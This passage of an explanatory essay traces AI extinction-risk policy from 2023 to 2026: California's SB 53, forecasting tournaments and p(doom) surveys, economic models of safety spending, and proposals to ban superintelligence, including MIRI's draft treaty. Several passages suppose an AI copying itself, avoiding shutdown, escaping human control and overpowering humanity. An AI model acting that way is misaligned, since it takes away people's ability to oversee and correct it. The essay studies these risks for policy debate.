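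In a letter published in 2025, OpenAI again urged California to follow federal and international standards. On September 29, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
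| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Limit on release | No release at an unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
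| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but each company can still decide how much risk is acceptable.

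## 2023 to 2025: the dispute over whether the probabilities can guide policy

California's lawmakers could pass SB 53 without agreeing on how large the risk was. But a pause or a ban would take products and freedom away from people who might not share the fear behind it, and they could reasonably ask where the risk estimates came from.

A bad estimate does little harm when the only policies on offer are research grants. But the treaty in the earlier example was worth signing only if the risk was above about 10%. If officials believed the risk was 20% when it was really 1%, they would impose a large burden on everyone for very little benefit. The quality of the estimates therefore became a political issue, and forecasters had already begun to test it.

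### A tournament about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events up to two years ahead. They made forecasts and explained them in writing, then debated them in teams and revised them.

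The organizers could not reward participants for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100, so they rewarded them for guessing what the others would forecast, on the theory that people who try hard to find the truth will make similar forecasts. They also offered bonuses for persuasive explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with AI specialists giving a median of 3% for extinction from AI and superforecasters giving 0.38%. The definition of extinction allowed for up to 5,000 survivors.

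Despite this eightfold gap, the two groups had similar priorities. When the organizers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred extra researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no one could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between their near-term and long-term forecasts may not reflect bias, since someone can consistently expect ordinary progress until 2030 and a disaster in 2060.

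The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts also dropped out.

### How the wording changes the answer

In the fall of 2023, after both open letters, AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers on a much larger scale, receiving answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those it contacted. In 2022, the median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was higher than the median for extinction from AI in general, but only about 150 people had answered each version of the question.

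*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same gap among many more people. The median was again 5% for the general question, which 1,321 people answered, and 10% for the narrower one, which 661 answered. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, and with samples that large the difference is unlikely to be chance. A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, so the deadline made little difference.

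The format of the question had a larger effect. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, they gave an average of only 9% to the "extremely bad" one. They were asked to assume that machines would come to outperform humans at everything, which should have made the number higher than for the general question about extinction, but it was much lower. People seem to give an outcome more weight when they aren't shown alternatives.

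Members of the public were far more sensitive to format. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

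The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Specialists with settled views would probably change their estimates much less than the public would, but even a tenfold drop would be larger than the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters.

AI Impacts also asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Fewer than 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause. Since more than 40% gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, some researchers with high-end estimates must have chosen the current pace or a faster one.

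Respondents may have thought that extra time would not make AI safer, or that its benefits were worth the risk. Fear of losing a race is not a good explanation, because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally.

### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and worriers

The tournament had covered dozens of topics. In April and May 2023, just after the pause letter, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study of AI alone and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned participants.

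Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years.

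According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

Some of the change was unrelated to the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. They had factored people's response to the danger into their forecasts, so public alarm could lower the estimates that campaigners were using to justify that alarm.

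Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

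Other questions would have changed mainly one group's views. Skeptics said they would respond most to new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many ordinary capability milestones would have changed few minds in either group.

A question that hardly narrows the gap can still affect a decision. In the institute's example, a concerned person whose estimate is 25% sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower it to 6.2%. That is below the 10.4% threshold in the treaty example, so they would switch to light rules. Learning the answer first would therefore be worth about 0.4 units to them. In the matching example for a skeptic at 1%, the worst answer would raise the estimate to only about 3.4%. The skeptic would choose light rules either way, so the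 answer would be worth nothing to them in this decision.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

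The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. A benchmark result in 2030 is unlikely to change either starting point.

Some skeptics nevertheless considered their own estimates alarming. One thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. This skeptic's threshold for action was evidently below 1%, so they could have agreed with the concerned group about policy while disagreeing about almost everything else.

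### Where the estimates stand

Later surveys have not narrowed the range of estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, though its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still describes the results as "coming soon".

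In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The sample therefore consisted of people already concerned about existential risk, much like the concerned participants of 2023.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
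| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned participants, after eight weeks | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical participants, after eight weeks | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Attendees of an existential-risk summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

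Forecasters have also begun asking how the future would differ if AI progressed faster or slower, which is closer to what a government considering a slowdown needs to know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The median expert also put the chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if progress was rapid. These forecasts don't show what a pause would achieve, because slowing AI by law might create problems that a natural slowdown would not.

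### The argument that governments should ignore the numbers

In July 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They objected to governments using the numbers to justify costly restrictions, but not to researchers or companies making such forecasts.

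Their argument starts with political legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The explanation matters more when a policy is expensive and mainly burdens some groups. Restricting open AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that use them. If officials cite a 10% risk, they must be able to explain why it is 10%, which they can do only if the forecaster can.

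Most forecasters justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of other drivers. No reference class is a perfect match, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the ones available for AI were useless. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

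A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate the frequency of large ones from them. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasts about AI depend on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if these estimates are right, they don't show whether people could control such an AI.

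Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only personal judgment. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

People trust personal judgment when it comes with a good record, but a good record of predicting elections does not show skill at predicting AI catastrophes. There is also a statistical problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor explain with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives an answer below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the risk of very rare events.

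They calculated how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by very little. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure, before the difference in skill outweighed luck.

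These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Nobody has such a record. Forecasters could build one, but it still would not show that their skill carried over to superintelligent AI.

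Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the published estimates were too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting. Some may also state a high p(doom) to show loyalty to the AI safety movement. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range.

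They acknowledged that other biases might push estimates down but did not examine them. In their view, people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their risk estimates, and in 2024 those people were citing high ones. They wanted governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

### Replies

Before the tournament began, the Forecasting Research Institute's own researchers had admitted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

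By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. It also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so these early results give no reason to prefer either the high estimates or the low ones.

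Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if officials were to trust any of the numbers, they should prefer the superforecasters'. That advice now looks weaker, although forecasters can underestimate AI's mathematical ability without underestimating its danger.

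Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities. She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a harder one to check because people understand such words very differently. When someone gives a number, others can see exactly what that person believes and how they revise it in response to events.

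She also argued that forecasts can be useful when no reference class fits well. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% two weeks later, while journalists were still publishing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on February 24.

This is a good example of a useful forecast about an unusual event. But the Metaculus forecast could be checked within three months, whereas a forecast of extinction by 2100 may never be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted forecasts of AI's measurable abilities and economic effects. Hickman took a similar position in reply, arguing that the exact p(doom) matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe.

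Hickman's more damaging reply was to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". She asked how much the restrictions would increase it. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology made the same objection, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that governments should also check whether their policies would help if the risk were high.

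Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reason not to impose a restriction without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the restriction would be harmful. Deciding who bears the burden is also a choice about values. The Future of Life Institute had put it on developers, and Belrose had put it on people who wanted a pause. Governments also make major decisions about war and epidemics without a probability that every reasonable person accepts.

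Another reader thought p(doom) was useless because it mixes up the danger with the response to it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if people do nothing. There is no clear equivalent for AI, since people create the danger and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. This is a sound objection to quoting one number in a policy debate. But an official choosing between two laws needs to know how the risk differs between them, which doesn't require knowing what would happen if nobody did anything.

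### A range instead of a number

Economists have mostly tried to work without a single agreed estimate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability into four components and constructed scenarios to match published guesses, from zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. They then asked how much a planner would be willing to pay to remove the risk, without predicting which guess was right. If a policy makes sense in most of the scenarios, policymakers can adopt it without first agreeing on a probability.

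*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, examines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. In the version that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, AI also brings a 1% chance each year of ending the world, and people have to decide when to stop.

Suppose people can stop AI at any time and keep their gains. Another year of AI makes them 10% richer in every later year but carries a 1% chance that there will be no later years. These effects balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year is then equivalent to losing 10% of a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth less than that, people should continue. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so eventually they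 should stop.

How soon depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. Economists often assume log utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. That ratio then takes about 40 years to reach ten. By then people are about 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance that AI has killed everyone is about one in three. Jones reports that log utility can justify a gamble of that size.

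If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much to well-being as the one before, the same starting figures imply that people should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of a little over 4%. Even unlimited wealth would then make life only a sixth better than it is now, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Under log utility, consumption can improve life without limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

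Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to stop AI because one expects much more benefit from great wealth. Surveys of p(doom) don't measure that expectation, and nobody has observed how people value consumption at 55 times today's level.

Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra goods. For example, if AI doubled someone's remaining years from 40 to 80, a 50% chance of immediate death would leave their expected years unchanged. That calculation includes only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

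### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people would develop AI and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. He began with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up roughly 4% of a year's economic output.

US government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones's basic calculation counts only people alive today. It does not rely on infinite values or trillions of future people, unlike the arguments that Narayanan and Kapoor had compared to Pascal's wager.

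Willingness to pay is not enough, because the money also has to reduce the risk. In Jones's model, people choose how much to spend over a period, at the end of which a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best amount satisfies

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Here, effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 times a person's annual consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

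The full model also assumes that some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any price, and that each further dollar achieves less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, Jones found that people should spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%.

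The other figures below come from solving the same equation with different risks, and with much less effective spending.

| Risk over ten years with no spending | Best annual share of output if a year's output achieves 50% of the possible reduction | Best share if it achieves 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | about 33% | about 17% |

If safety spending works as well as in the baseline, it is worth starting once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. If it works a tenth as well, the threshold is about 3.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would spend nearly a sixth of the economy in the first case and nothing in the second. Researchers have asked thousands of people for their p(doom), but the surveys did not measure how well safety spending works, which matters just as much to this decision.

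Jones also ran the model many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share of output to spend averaged more than 8%, and in most cases it was at least 1%. The exceptions combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

Using a range does not settle the dispute over the numbers, since someone has to choose the range. Jones's upper limit of 2% looks cautious beside the surveys, where the typical researcher answered 5% or 10%. But the college graduates who answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 30 million, and at that risk the best amount to spend in his model is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that Jones had no better basis for his upper limit than forecasters had for their estimates.

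The result supports spending on safety more clearly than it supports a pause. Jones took the growth from AI as given, so the only cost in his model is the money spent. A long pause would also delay that growth and any medical advances that came with it, and the results of the first model depended heavily on how much those are worth.

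## 2025: official retreat and the call for a ban on superintelligence

In 2025, while Jones was calculating how much of the economy to spend on AI safety, the US government was losing interest in the subject. Campaigners who had asked for a six-month pause began asking for an indefinite ban on superintelligence.

### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit, the latest in the series that began at Bletchley Park, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, opened his speech by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025). He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Associated Press, 2025). He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns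 should "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

More than 60 countries signed the summit's closing declaration, which was mostly about making AI open, accessible and sustainable. Vance refused to sign it, according to Deseret News (2025). Britain also refused, but for a different reason. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The declaration said little about catastrophic risk and restricted nobody, so refusing to sign it was not a vote against a pause. The American speech was the more important change, because the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen months earlier.

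A few months later, a podcast host asked Vance whether the government could step in to stop an AI that was out of control. He said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)).

Vance's objection can apply even if the risk is large. In Grace's model of the race, even a vice president who privately put the chance of doom at 30% would do best to keep building. But the objection is to a pause by one country, and it would be much weaker against a treaty that also bound China, provided each side could verify the other's compliance.

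### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fearmongering

David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, went further in October. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Regulatory capture means using regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hold back start-ups. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53 and opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for ten years.

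Critics had called the extinction statement marketing in 2023, and this was a similar charge from someone with much more power. The new charge is easier to test, because SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties and so is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. The law may still have suited Anthropic, which already published safety plans and would spend less on complying than a rival that didn't.

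Reid Hoffman, who had dismissed the pause letter as "virtue signaling", defended Anthropic, in which his venture capital firm had invested, as "one of the good guys". Dario Amodei published a statement correcting what he called inaccurate claims about the company's positions. He also said he strongly agreed with Vance that policy should maximize AI's helpful uses and minimize harmful ones.

Whether Anthropic hoped to gain from regulation has no bearing on the size of the risk. Sacks's other argument is more relevant to policy. He said that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. For someone who believes this, any rule that slows American companies has a serious hidden drawback, so justifying it requires a higher risk estimate.

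### Amodei's 25%

A month before Sacks's attack, Amodei gave one of the year's most widely quoted risk estimates. At an event in Washington on September 17, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* explained as the probability that AI goes wrong and, specifically, destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%.

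Amodei set no deadline and did not say that the bad outcomes all involved extinction. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed future, so he was probably speaking loosely. He had earlier estimated a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war. A Windows Central headline, *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job losses*, attached the number to unemployment, which Amodei had discussed separately in the same interview.

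On any of these readings, it is a high-end estimate, but Amodei did not want a halt. He had told a podcast in July that he got "very angry when people call me a doomer" who wants to slow things down (Fortune, 2025). His father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, and he thought about the people a delay would fail to save. He also argued in a January 2026 essay that AI was so valuable that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow down, according to Quartz.

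An example with invented figures shows how these views combine. Suppose that a catastrophe does 100 units of harm and a halt forgoes 5 units of benefits. If China joins, the halt cuts the risk in half. If China stays out, the risk rises by a fifth because a less careful developer takes the lead. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the halt prevents 12.5 units of expected harm in the first case and adds 5 in the second. After counting the lost benefits, the halt is worth trying only if the chance that China joins is above 57%.

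For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the required chance is 43%. Doubling the risk estimate therefore makes less difference than one might expect, and someone who puts the risk at 25% could come to support a halt by becoming more hopeful about China, without changing their p(doom). Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026.

### A ban with conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the day before Amodei's interview. The title nearly summarizes the book's argument, which Yudkowsky had made more briefly in a 2023 article in TIME. The book proposed an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

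The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on September 22, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Suggested prohibitions included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. Most of these lines would still allow companies to train larger models, so people with quite low risk estimates could support them. The signatories left governments to choose the lines, and most of the disagreement would begin with that choice.

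The Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on October 22. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry also signed. The Center for AI Safety's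 newsletter soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months unless extended, whether or not AI had become safer, while the ban proposed in 2025 would last until its conditions were met, which might take decades or never happen. Stuart Russell, who signed both proposals, said the new one was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) nevertheless called it a ban.

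The first condition changes how disagreement about p(doom) affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that governments should not impose restrictions based on estimates that experts could not agree on. Under the Statement, the same disagreement would keep the restriction in place, because there is no scientific consensus on safety while some experts put the risk at 2% and others at 50%. Whether development is allowed or prohibited by default could therefore determine policy for a generation, even if no one changes their estimate.

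The second condition doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Even if scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, the ban would continue until the public wanted the technology, and people might oppose it because they feared for their jobs or did not want to hand over so much power. The institute's announcement listed the loss of jobs and civil liberties among its concerns, as well as extinction, and came with a poll.

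The Statement covered less AI than the pause letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models. It applied only to AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which nobody had built. Companies could still sell existing systems and develop specialized ones for medicine or energy. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, and the Statement did not specify where developers should stop, who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

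### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at MIRI tried to fill those gaps a month later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles and explained the precedents for each, mostly from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They expected the halt to last decades if necessary.

They also argued that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt, and noted that many experts put the chance at around 10%. They argued that governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison is a good argument that 10% is a very large risk, but it doesn't establish that a halt is worth the benefits lost, because nuclear safety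 rules still allow nuclear power.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body under them would run it. Its limits on training are in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
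| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10<sup>23</sup> operations |

The upper limit is the same as the one proposed for MAGIC in 2023, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about three times that much computing power to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already over the limit. People could keep using them but could not improve them much.

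Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to monitoring. Owners would keep their chips. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so small clusters would be of little use for cheating. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that chips were running old models and not training new ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

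Scher and colleagues thought clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. They were unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expected those below 100 to be hard to find. They suggested using sales records, tax-funded purchases of old chips, sting operations and rewards such as cheap electricity to bring in the rest.

The agreement's most unusual provision is a ban on some research. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week. The agreement would therefore prohibit work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI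 chips. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers, so tracking them seemed feasible. They called the research ban regrettable but necessary.

Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large clusters. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. The draft adds conditions to Yudkowsky's earlier idea of airstrikes, such as a public explanation of each strike and a ban on seizing territory.

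A weakness of the inspection system is that surprise inspections of suspected sites need the consent of the whole executive council, whose only members at first are China and the United States. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. A government that found a hidden project this way might have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

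Scher and colleagues knew that no government was ready to sign, so they outlined a gradual approach. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, hotlines and research on verification. Next, they would exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then test inspections and negotiate limits before the full agreement took effect. The early steps require little of either country and would make sense even at a risk of 2%. They would also let the two countries find out whether they could check on each other before deciding on a halt.

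Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments by centralizing chips and tracking researchers, although they thought an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more. They shared part of Vance's worry, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, but unlike him they concluded that both countries had to stop together.

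### From a high estimate to a treaty

An August 2026 paper examined how much of this policy follows from the danger alone. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, were developing a way to check whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. They tested it on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose argument they divided into four claims:

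1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. Systems trained this way will not have goals compatible with human survival.
3. A misaligned superintelligence could escape human control and overpower humanity.
4. The first such failure would be final, with no usable warning and no second attempt.

Someone who gives each of the four claims a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the chance that all four are true at about 66%. That estimate is very high, but it does not by itself justify signing a treaty. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that justifying one requires two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. They found that the book argues for these "far less fully".

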